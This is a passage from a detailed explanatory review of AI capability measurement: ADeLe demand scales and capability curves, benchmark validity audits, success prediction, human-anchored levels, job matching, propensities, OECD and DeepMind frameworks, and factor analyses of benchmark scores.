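Once the items have grades, an evaluator can measure a model's capabilities without comparing it to other models. Six levels on 18 scales make about 100 trillion combinations, far too many to test, so Zhou and colleagues draw a separate characteristic curve for each scale:

1. Run the model on all the items and mark its answers.
2. For each level of the chosen demand, keep only the items whose other demands are no higher.
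3. Calculate the success rate at each level.
4. Fit a logistic curve to these rates.
5. Take the level at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's capability.

The second step is meant to prevent other demands from causing most of the failures. In the table above, both questions are at level 2 for identifying relevant information, but only the population question counts towards the curve for that demand. The medical question has other demands as high as 5, and a model that failed it would probably have lacked medical knowledge. It counts only towards the curve for applied sciences.

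The preprint illustrates this by assessing Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, on knowledge of natural sciences. Of the 16,108 items, 3,785 remain after the second step: 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. The model answers 62% of them correctly, and its curve crosses 50% at level 4.3.

The model cannot answer every question up to level 4.3. It fails nearly half of the questions at level 4, which require undergraduate natural science and make no higher demand of any other kind. If the curve had a slope of 1, the model would reach 90% success only at about level 2.1, which is middle-school science. The 4.3 figure also does not predict how the model will do on a science question that requires level-5 logic, because the second step removes such questions.

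The capability estimate depends less on the mix of questions than the overall score does. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower the model's overall score from 62% to below 40%. The success rate at each level would stay the same, and the capability estimate would remain 4.3 because the fit gives equal weight to every level with at least 100 items.

### Problems with the curves

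A model's estimated capability can depend on what else the items at each level require, but not on how many items there are. Suppose half of the science questions at level 4 have no other demand above 2, and a model answers 70% of them. The other half also require level-4 logic, and it answers 40% of those. Its success rate at level 4 is 55%. In a battery where nine out of ten such questions require the logic, the rate would be 43%, and the model's estimated knowledge of science would fall even though the model hadn't changed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how demands are combined in the battery's items.

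The Policy Lab's analysis identifies a related problem with models whose capabilities are uneven. Suppose a question requires formal sciences at level 4 and natural sciences at level 3, and the model's capabilities are 6 and 1. The model will probably fail because its natural-science capability is too low. But the question counts towards the formal-science curve, not the natural-science curve, because formal science is its highest demand. The failure lowers the estimate of the model's stronger capability and leaves the estimate of the weaker one unchanged. A measurement layout would handle this case better because it estimates all the capabilities together, though the evaluator would have to specify how they combine.

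The scales also overlap. Two pairs have correlations above 0.8 across the battery, and both pairs include conceptualisation and abstraction. Zhou and colleagues argue that two demands are still distinct if an item can have a high level of one and a low level of the other. This is a reasonable test of whether the concepts differ, but measuring the two capabilities separately requires enough items of this kind in the battery. For some scales the battery has few hard items, and only one item at level 5 counts towards the curve for verbal expression.

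The curves also aren't corrected for guessing. A model that guesses at random whenever it can't solve a four-option question will score 50% at the level where it can solve only a third of the questions.

Zhou and colleagues calculate a model's capability as the area under its curve from level 0 upwards, which avoids negative values. This area almost equals the 50% point when the curve starts near 100%, but the two differ for very weak models. A weak model's curve may start at 30% and never reach 50%, yet with a slope of 0.5 the model would still have a capability of 0.7.

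Very strong models are hard to measure because the battery has no levels above 5. Suppose a model's success rate falls from 80% at level 1 to 70% at level 5. A logistic curve through those two points doesn't reach 50% until about level 11. To keep estimates from running so high, the researchers add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half of the total weight. Zero success at that level is a plausible assumption, but any capability estimate above 5 then depends partly on a point that doesn't come from any test item.

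Differences between models are often large enough to be detected despite these problems. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from three families: OpenAI's models up to o1, Meta's Llama models, and small Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. The reasoning models were clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning, and also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, though the result for modelling other minds is based on only about 300 items.

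### An audit of 14 benchmarks

The grades also show what a benchmark requires, and an evaluator can compare this with what its makers say it measures. In *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* (2026), the ADeLe Team, who are the researchers behind the method, did this for 14 of the 20 benchmarks. They sorted the relevant scales for each benchmark into those it claims and measures, those it claims but doesn't measure, and those it measures without claiming to. Each benchmark then received a validity percentage:

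| Benchmark | Subject | Scales listed | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | Scientific problem-solving | 5 | 40% |
| Omni-Math | Olympiad mathematics | 6 | 33% |
| ChemLLMBench | Chemistry | 8 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 6 | 17% |
| Math | Competition mathematics | 6 | 17% |
| Nine others | Law, medicine, dates and more | 2–6 | 0% |

The post doesn't give a formula, but the percentages are consistent with dividing the number of scales a benchmark both claims and measures by the number of scales listed. SciBench would then have two out of five.

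The post also leaves out the preprint's two criteria for deciding whether a benchmark measures a demand. The benchmark should be sensitive, meaning its items cover a wide range of levels of the demand it is meant to measure. It should also be specific, meaning its items vary little in other demands. Several tests of reasoning about time, for example, covered too narrow a range of levels to be sensitive.

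These criteria make sense for a test meant to locate the limit of a model's capability, but they are too strict as a general standard of validity. The reasoning section of LiveBench is one of the benchmarks with a score of 0%, yet it includes zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. Nobody can solve these reliably without logic. The section probably scores 0% because the puzzles cover few levels, and this narrow range may partly reflect a small sample, since the battery includes only 56 items from the section. A test with a narrow range can still show whether a model meets a fixed standard.

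The percentage also depends on how the auditors translate claims into scales. None of the 18 scales covers reasoning about time, so a benchmark that claims to measure it has to count as a test of something else. The audit lists four scales for MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations, but omits knowledge of applied sciences, the scale that includes medicine. Splitting or merging scales also changes the percentage. The audit lists metacognition once for SciBench, although ADeLe has three scales for it. If all three count as measured but unclaimed, listing them separately would lower SciBench's percentage from 40% to 29%.

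The lists of unclaimed demands are therefore more useful than the percentages. The Chinese civil service exam is supposed to test logical reasoning, but the grades suggest that its questions also require knowledge of applied and social sciences. A benchmark maker can then replace some of the questions or test that knowledge separately. A validity score of 0% doesn't identify which questions to change, and it doesn't mean that the exam requires no logic.

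### Predicting success on new questions

If the demands matter to models, an evaluator should be able to use them to predict which questions a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its only inputs were a question's 18 demands and its unguessability. They compared these predictors with two that use the text of the question. One was a random forest that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other was Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to predict success.

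The predictors were evaluated on AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a random item the model got right than to a random item it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual success rates. Suppose a predictor gives 100 items an 80% chance of success and the model gets 74 right, a gap of 6 percentage points. It gives another 300 items a 30% chance and the model gets 99 right, a gap of 3 points. The average gap, weighted by the number of items, is 3.75 points, so the calibration error is 0.0375.

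A predictor needs both a low calibration error and a high AUROC. One that always predicts the model's average success rate can have a calibration error of zero on familiar tasks, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every item the same probability.

The researchers tested the predictors on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks they had left out of training, and on whole benchmarks they had left out. The table shows averages for the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones. Each cell gives the AUROC first and then the calibration error:

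| Test items | Demands | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
| New tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

These figures come from the preprint. The supplement to the *Nature* version gives AUROCs of 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 for the demands, which round to the same numbers.

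On familiar tasks, the predictor based on demands ranks items no better than the fine-tuned model, though its probabilities are more accurate. Once the items have grades, it also needs much less computation. Training took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. On new material, the predictor based on demands ranks items better. The embeddings predictor does slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, probably because it has learned which topics and wordings go with easy questions in the benchmarks it has seen.

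The demands' average advantage over the fine-tuned predictor on new benchmarks nearly disappears for o1, the strongest model in the study. The demands have an AUROC of 0.71 for o1, compared with 0.70 for the fine-tuned predictor. For GPT-4o, the figures are 0.83 and 0.74. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery has too few very hard items to challenge models as strong as o1. If so, the method will be least useful for the newest models until the battery includes harder items.

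An AUROC of 0.84 on a mixed battery may also overstate how useful the predictions are within one task. The 20 benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, so a predictor scores better just by assigning a model a higher chance of success on school exam questions than on olympiad questions. A company that wants to know which of its invoices a model will misread would need predictions that distinguish between much more similar items.

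GPT-4o graded the demands and was also one of the models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict. One might suspect that it gave high grades to questions it found hard itself. The researchers checked by repeating the predictions with grades from the other two models:

| Grader | Agreement with people | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
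| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The last three columns show AUROC. GPT-4o remained the most predictable model on familiar tasks whichever model did the grading, so the result isn't explained by GPT-4o grading its own test. The small loss with Llama 3.1 8B shows that useful predictions don't require very accurate grades. This is reassuring for anyone who wants predictions, but it makes an AUROC of 0.84 weak evidence that each scale measures what it is named for. The three scales for atypicality, volume and unguessability reach 0.74 on familiar tasks by themselves.

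The random forest learns directly from each model's successes and failures, not from its capability profile, so its accuracy is stronger evidence for the demand grades than for profile figures like 4.3. Zhou and colleagues tested the profiles separately with a simple formula. It applies a logistic curve to the difference between capability and demand on each scale, then averages the results together with the chance of guessing correctly. The version that ranked items best had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11. The profiles therefore help predict which items a model will get right, but the probabilities they give are off by about 11 percentage points on average.

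The evidence so far is weaker than the preprint's claim that the method allows for "causal" explanations of success and failure. The researchers predicted results on existing questions and didn't change one demand while holding the others fixed. In the blind test of the measurement layout, predictions for one agent were almost perfect although the explanation behind them was wrong, and the same could happen here. For example, a model that fails questions with high demands for logic may fail them because they also tend to have long answers.

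### Models that have passed level 5

The ADeLe Team acknowledge that models and agents much more powerful than those in the study have appeared since the preprint. They are asking other researchers to help define new versions of the scales.

The Policy Lab's analysis uses scores for 21 models, including the original 15. It combines the 18 scales into ten groups and plots the scores against the models' release dates. In every group, at least one model and the trend line for the leading models have passed level 5. Progress looks roughly linear in nearly all of the groups. On the volume scale, a straight line means that the length of task models can handle has grown exponentially, as METR has also found.

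The trends are more believable than the latest levels, because no item in the battery has a grade above 5. The scores leave out Anthropic's Claude models. All the tests were text-only and without tools, whereas many people now use models as agents that run programs and search the web. A score above 5 on volume does not mean that a model would succeed on half of all 16-hour jobs, because only 48 items at level 5 count towards that curve and the battery contains exam-style questions rather than work projects.

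Zhou and colleagues plan to extend the scales without changing the existing levels. Graders would first apply the current rubrics, then regrade only the items that received 5+, using a second rubric that runs from 5 to 10+. In principle, older models' measured capabilities would barely change, because those models would fail nearly all the new items. The team would need reliable grades for questions that few people can answer. Differences that were easy to describe at the lower levels, such as the one between middle-school and high-school science, have no obvious equivalent above graduate study.

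## Anchoring demand levels to people, jobs and behavioural tendencies

A rubric puts demands in order but doesn't measure the distance between them. On ADeLe's scales, a question at level 4 for natural sciences requires more knowledge than one at level 3, but the rubric can't establish how much more, or whether level 4 for natural sciences is as demanding as level 4 for verbal comprehension. Readers of a capability profile will compare the scales anyway, and most will conclude that a model with a 5 for knowledge and a 3 for logic is weaker at logic.

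As a rule of thumb, ADeLe's designers held that success should become about ten times rarer among people with each higher demand level. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds.

### From a success rate to a level

Researchers have test results only for particular groups, not for a random sample of humanity. For example, 15-year-olds take PISA, an international school test, and volunteers take ICAR, a free online intelligence test. ICAR's original participants had an average age of 26, and about three quarters lived in the United States. Romero and colleagues collected text-only questions from five such sources, had a language model grade the questions with ADeLe's rubrics, and asked five language models to extrapolate the results from the tested groups to the world population.

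One PISA question gives a formula that relates a man's steps per minute to the length of his steps, and asks for his walking speed. In the PISA sample, 19% got it right. The prompt describes the sample, states this figure and asks what percentage of all people alive in 2025 would succeed under similar exam conditions. The model has to allow for age, access to education, forgetting, health and cognitive decline. The researchers then turn the estimated share p into a level:

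L = −log_B(p)

The base B is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. Suppose a model estimates that 8% of the world's people would solve the walking problem. With a base of 10, the problem is at level 1.1, and one that 0.8% could solve would be at level 2.1. The paper also uses a version that adds half a level, which puts the walking problem at 1.6 but keeps the same distance between levels.

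### How far to trust the extrapolation

Without a true figure for the world, Romero and colleagues checked a smaller step. They gave each model the success rate of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test. The table compares the results with simply using the subgroup's own rate as the estimate:

| Test | Average error, five models | Average error, subgroup's own rate | Correlation with true rates, five models | Correlation, subgroup's own rate |
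|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3–4 points | 7 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 9–11 points | not reported | 0.76–0.83 | not reported |
| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | 12–16 points | 13 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the models roughly halved the error. On TIMSS, leaving the raw subgroup rates unadjusted would have been better, because all five models ordered the questions less accurately than those rates did, and three also had larger errors. The check is easier than the real task because the subgroup is part of the whole sample.

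On TIMSS, the models' estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.59 in a group of countries that includes the United States, England and Australia, but at about 0.02 in a group that includes Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues see this as reassuring evidence that the method fails predictably as cultural distance from the models' training data grows. But the difference is a serious weakness in a scale meant to represent the world, because most people don't live in English-speaking countries.

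The choice of model also affects the estimates. For ICAR, DeepSeek-V3.1's world estimates seem to have differed from the participants' actual success rates by 17 percentage points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. Some difference is to be expected because most participants were students, but the two models' estimates of its size can't both be correct.

### How much rarer success becomes with each level

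Romero and colleagues then compared ADeLe's levels with the estimated world success rates. For each group of scales, they kept the items for which no other demand was higher, averaged the difficulty at each level and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line gives the base:

| Scales | Estimated base | How much rarer success becomes over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000 times |
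| Attention and scan | 17 | about 300 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 45 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 times |
| Conceptualisation | 3.2 | 10 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3 times |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 2.6 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6 times |

If these figures are roughly right, the same level represents very different degrees of difficulty on different scales. If half of all people could solve a level 2 question on either scale, about a fifth could solve a level 4 question on the comprehension scale, but only about one in 2,000 could on the volume scale. The researchers suggest rewriting the upper levels of some rubrics, for example by finding harder items for levels 4 and 5 of comprehension.

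I would not convert any model's profile with these bases yet.

 

Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and the questions come mostly from school tests and short reasoning tests, which have few hard items. With a base of 10, level 5 represents what about one person in 100,000 can do, which is far too rare to measure with such tests. For modelling other minds, the slope is negative, which would mean that questions become easier as the demand rises. The line for spatial reasoning implies that only about 3% of the world's people would solve a question at level 1, although that level is meant for things at least 10% can do.

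The reference population also affects what "human level" means. This scale uses the whole world population, which includes babies and people with dementia, so a model can match the typical human on it more easily than it can match a healthy, educated adult. Romero and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their scale to the metre, whose original definition mattered less than the fact that everyone used it. This comparison supports using the scale as a common standard, but it doesn't justify headlines saying that AI has reached "human level" on it.

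### Matching capabilities to jobs

Employers usually care more about whether a job needs a capability than about how rare that capability is. In their workplace study, Prunty and colleagues used a measurement layout to infer profiles for six models and also examined which work would suit them. Grading work tasks with the same rubrics as the test questions would answer this more directly, but few workplaces have a collection of written tasks to grade.

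The researchers surveyed employees instead and kept 410 of 539 questionnaires after checking their quality. The respondents worked in six areas, including warehouses, programming and sales. Each chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included checking or analysing data. For each activity, they then designed a "robot helper" by picking five of 18 capabilities and dividing 100 points among them.

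These points measure importance, which is different from a demand level. A receptionist and a court interpreter might both give language 40 points, although the interpreter needs far more of it. The resulting suitability score can therefore rank models for an activity, but it isn't a probability that a model will succeed. The formula is

S = (w₁θ₁^p + ... + w_Kθ_K^p)^(1/p)

Here each w is a capability's share of the points, and each θ is the model's level of that capability on a scale without logarithms. The compensatory parameter p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 0 the formula becomes a weighted geometric mean. Suppose an activity depends equally on two capabilities. One model has levels of 8 and 2, and another has 4.5 for both:

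| p | Uneven model (8 and 2) | Even model (4.5 and 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| −1 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Very large and negative | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The uneven model is the better choice only if its strength can fully compensate for its weakness. Prunty and colleagues set p to 0 as a neutral default and treat its value as the employer's decision. However, the soft minimum they used to infer the capabilities is equivalent to a p of −1, so they assume less compensation when they measure the models than when they match them to work.

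In this case the choice made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score for all 18 activities at the default setting, and for 17 of them at every value of p the researchers tried. Gemini 3 Flash came second for all 18 at the default, and the other four models were close together. For nearly every activity, the employees gave most weight to much the same capabilities: planning, language, and factual, working and procedural memory. The models differed most in planning and in controlling and combining information, so the two that did well in these areas scored highest for almost every activity. The order changed slightly for social activities, with GPT-4o mini leading the lower four at building rapport.

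For choosing among these six models, the matching is therefore little better than picking the strongest one. It may be more useful for deciding what to automate. When Prunty and colleagues multiplied suitability by an activity's importance, the best candidates for automation were research, administration and data analysis. Nobody has yet checked these recommendations against how models perform in the jobs.

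Some of the similarity between activities may come from the questionnaire. People can easily see that they plan and remember things, but they rarely notice themselves keeping track of hidden objects. Each respondent could also pick only five capabilities. Their answers describe how people do the work, and a model may do it differently, for example by relying on patterns learned from existing code where a programmer might plan.

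The profiles describe base models on their own, but companies increasingly deploy these models with tools, external memory and other software. Prunty and colleagues point out that a monitor that tracks background activity effectively supplies object permanence, the models' weakest capability. An employer might therefore reject a model for a weakness that the deployed system doesn't have.

### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

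A model may be capable of a task and still fail because of how it tends to behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls such tendencies propensities and extends the demand-based approach to them.

More of a capability should never hurt, which is why a rising logistic curve can describe it. More of a propensity can hurt. Suppose a model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Success requires a propensity within an ideal band, and the researchers describe this with two logistic curves, one rising and one falling:

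P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is the logistic curve, θ is the model's propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper ends of the band. The steepness is a = a₀ + e^(1/r) − 1, where a₀ is the basic steepness and r is half the band's width. It increases as the band narrows. The factor A = 1/σ(ar)² scales the result so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band.

For the gambling question, the paper's illustration has a band from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a₀ at 1, the formula gives these results:

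| Risk aversion | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 4% | 54% | 100% | 54% | 17% | 4% |

The width of the band depends on the item. If a model that likes red has to choose the pot with more money, a slight preference makes it fail when the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101. Only a much stronger preference makes it fail when the blue pot holds $200. If a propensity can never be too strong, u is infinite, the second curve equals 1 and the ordinary capability formula remains.

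The formula assumes that a model with the right propensity always succeeds, so it suits only items that demand little capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 graded the ends of each band using rubrics from −3 to 3. Twelve models then answered the questions without a system prompt and with system prompts that pushed them towards either extreme by varying amounts.

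The measured propensity usually followed the prompt. The two correlated at 0.9 or more in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, although several models hardly became more or less introverted when told to. This is good evidence that the method detects a shift in propensity. It also means that a propensity score describes a model together with its prompt, so an evaluator would have to measure it again for each deployment.

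The researchers trained random forests to predict success from the 18 ADeLe demands, with and without the propensity grades. One test set had 360 questions, half of which couldn't be answered from the text supplied, so a tendency to answer regardless should matter. Adding the grade for that tendency raised the average AUROC (the chance of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure) by about 0.02, for example from 0.67 to 0.69 with a neutral prompt. Adding the other three propensities made almost no difference, which suggests that the gain didn't come merely from having more inputs.

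In tests on six ordinary benchmarks, adding three propensities made no significant difference for new questions from benchmarks used in training. For benchmarks left out of training, it produced a small but statistically significant gain of 0.019, with improvements for 10 of the 12 models. The forests used the questions' propensity grades rather than the models' measured propensities, so the experiment doesn't show that a score from the special questions predicts behaviour elsewhere. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, which they have not yet tested.

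### Levels assigned by experts

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, also rates AI against human abilities, but experts decide the levels. Its AI Capability Indicators, released as a trial version in June 2025, cover nine abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago (level 1) to reproducing every aspect of the human ability (level 5).

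Experts look for the highest level at which AI performs reliably. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, they use formal tests where these exist and fill the gaps with competitions, studies of single systems and their own judgement. This lets the OECD rate creativity and social interaction, which have few good tests, and robots, which text benchmarks can't assess. A minister can also understand the description of a level without knowing what any benchmark contains.

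The drawback is that nobody can recalculate a rating from data. The ratings describe the state of the art in general, so a particular system may lack abilities that its field's rating implies. The steps between levels mark qualitative advances for AI, and there is no reason to think that the step from 2 to 3 is as large in language as in manipulation. The human standard also varies, since some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

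Expert panels are also slow. The published ratings, all between levels 2 and 3, date from November 2024. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* leaves reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to the next edition. The ADeLe Team consider deriving levels from test results and checking them by prediction more robust, but accept that the OECD's simpler approach can be useful to policy makers.

The OECD has since connected its indicators to jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure* calculates the gap between AI's capabilities and each occupation's requirements. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administration, and largest for work that involves contextual judgement, responsibility and dealing with people. Unlike the employees' importance points, the gap measures how far AI falls short of what a job requires, but any error in the experts' ratings also affects it.

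### Levels set by a sample of adults

Google DeepMind's framework uses people differently, by having them take the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes the framework as a way to track progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches the full range of human cognitive abilities. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. An AI system would attempt secret tasks for each faculty, and a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's score would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms.

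Percentiles compare scales more directly than rubrics do. If a system outperforms 80% of adults at reasoning and 30% at social cognition, it is weaker at social cognition by human standards. The human reference group is also much more stable than a population of AI models, and percentiles don't rely on a language model's estimates of how people would perform.

But a percentile doesn't describe what makes a task hard. A system at the 80th percentile for reasoning might fail some questions that most people find easy, and we can't predict which ones from its score. The percentile also depends on the tasks chosen for each faculty, just as a benchmark score does. And percentiles stop being informative at the top. A system that outperforms everyone in a sample of 1,000 people might be as good as the best person in 1,000 or the best in a million, whereas a demand scale can continue upwards as long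 as someone can write and grade harder items.

The framework tests whole systems, including their built-in tools, so its results should be closer to real deployment than profiles of base models. Burnell and colleagues recognise that including tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the web, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz still doesn't test memory.

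The framework has no results to judge so far. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. When Google announced the framework, Burnell and Kelly also launched a public competition to build the missing evaluations.

Outside the framework, researchers could use the human sample's success rate on each item to check language models' extrapolations against a broad group of real adults. Google DeepMind could run this check itself if it wanted to keep the questions secret. The sample leaves out children and adults who didn't finish secondary school, so language models would still have to estimate those groups' success rates.

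## Capabilities inferred from the scores of many models

ADeLe has 18 scales, the OECD lists nine abilities and Google DeepMind's framework has ten faculties. Experts drew up each list based mostly on ideas about human minds, and language models' abilities may not divide up the same way. Planning and spatial reasoning could be a single skill in a model, and a model could have skills that people have no name for.

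Population-based methods infer capabilities by giving many models many tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. If models that are good at school mathematics are nearly always good at competition mathematics, but not always at answering questions about stories, the two mathematics tests probably depend on a shared capability. Researchers don't have to decide in advance that mathematics is a capability, and the result can contradict what the benchmark makers believed. The method also takes little effort, because it works with published scores. Psychologists have used it since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a general intelligence to explain why children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory grew out of studies of this kind.

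### From correlations to factors

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied the method to 29 models and 27 of the tasks in HELM. These are the correlations between six of the tasks:

| | GSM8K | MATH | HellaSwag | NarrativeQA | ICE | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
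| MATH (competition mathematics) | | 1 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | | | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | | | | 1 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ICE (predicting the next word, international English) | | | | | 1 | 0.96 |
| The Pile (predicting the next word, mixed texts) | | | | | | 1 |

Three pairs of tasks have correlations of 0.96 or 0.97, and every other correlation is between 0.30 and 0.76. The high values are convergent evidence, since models' scores on one mathematics test closely track their scores on another with different questions. The lower values are discriminant evidence. If GSM8K had also correlated with ICE at 0.96, the table would give no reason to think that GSM8K measures mathematics in particular.

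Factor analysis turns such patterns into estimates of hidden variables, called factors. It describes a model's score on a test as

score = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + ... + error

Each F is the model's level on one factor, and each λ, called a loading, is how strongly the test depends on that factor. The error term covers anything specific to the test, such as an unusual answer format.

With one factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. No loading can exceed 1, so a correlation of 0.96 between GSM8K and MATH means both have loadings of at least 0.96. The same is true of ICE and The Pile. GSM8K and ICE would then have to correlate at 0.92 or more, but their actual correlation is 0.30, so a single factor can't explain the table.

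The first principal component, the weighted sum of the six scores that captures the most variation, still accounts for about 70% of it. It is this large because all the correlations between the scores are positive. A study can therefore find that one factor explains most of the differences between models even when the scores reflect several distinct capabilities.

The correlations also do not determine what the factors are. When there are two or more, many different sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well. Researchers usually pick the set in which each test depends mainly on one factor, then look at the tests and name the factors. The results therefore still depend partly on human judgement about which capabilities exist.

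### One factor, two or three

Burnell and colleagues settled on three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together, these account for 82% of the variation in the models' scores. Their best evidence against a single ability is that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50).

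Twenty-nine models are very few for 27 tests, and the fit was poor. The analysis scored 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.90 is the usual minimum. A Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, also produced three factors. But two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, while no other model scored above 1.04. These two models account for nearly four fifths of the variation in reasoning scores, so the factor may describe whatever set them apart from the other 27. "Reasoning" is also a loose name for the factor, since a test of spotting toxic comments has one of the higher loadings on it.

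*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found only one factor, which accounted for 85% of the variation among 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The share was the same among 88 models on an older set of language tests. Across 100 random draws of two separate groups of tests, the general factors from the two groups correlated at 0.99 on average. The choice of models and tests favoured this result, because the models ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters and 19 of the 22 leaderboard tests came from one collection of multiple-choice exams. When Ilić and Gignac later removed near-duplicates from the leaderboard and analysed 591 models, the general factor's share was 66%. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), they concluded that the general factor reflects achievement more than intelligence.

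More recent data also have one large dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis that the research organisation Epoch AI ran in 2025 on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half of the variation, and the second was barely larger than random data would produce. Models score high on this second component if they are good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

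Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first principal component of benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The pattern Epoch AI calls "Claudiness" is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

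The estimated size of the general factor also varies with when the models were released. Krakauer analysed four benchmarks in successive periods and found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models had arrived. This is weak evidence that the general factor has shrunk, because four models can't produce more than three components, so even random scores would give a large first one. A fall is still plausible if developers have begun to specialise.

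### Capabilities that cannot appear as factors

Suppose that a model's score on a test is its reading ability plus its skill at logic. If every model reads equally well, reading adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the correlations unchanged. Factor analysis will then attribute all the differences to logic, even though no model could pass the test without reading. If instead no model can do logic, it will attribute all the differences to reading. The ADeLe Team consider this a main reason the studies disagree. Each study used a different generation of models and a limited set of tests, so different capabilities happened to vary.

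Ilić's study began with 60 tests, nearly all with four options, and kept the 22 on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more, just above the 25% expected from guessing. Dropping the others was sensible because most of the scores on them were close to noise, but it was also likely to remove evidence of any capability that only a few models had. Krakauer points out that a benchmark also becomes uninformative once leading models all score close to 100%, because there is no variation left to analyse.

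When every current model has a capability, researchers could restore some variation in it by including older and weaker models. Burnell and colleagues also suggest removing parts of a model and testing each damaged version. Neither step helps with a capability that no model has yet, which may be the one a safety evaluator most wants to watch for. A demand-based test can include items that require such a capability, and a model that fails them gets a low level on the scale for that capability, provided it can meet the items' other demands.

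### The Epoch Capabilities Index

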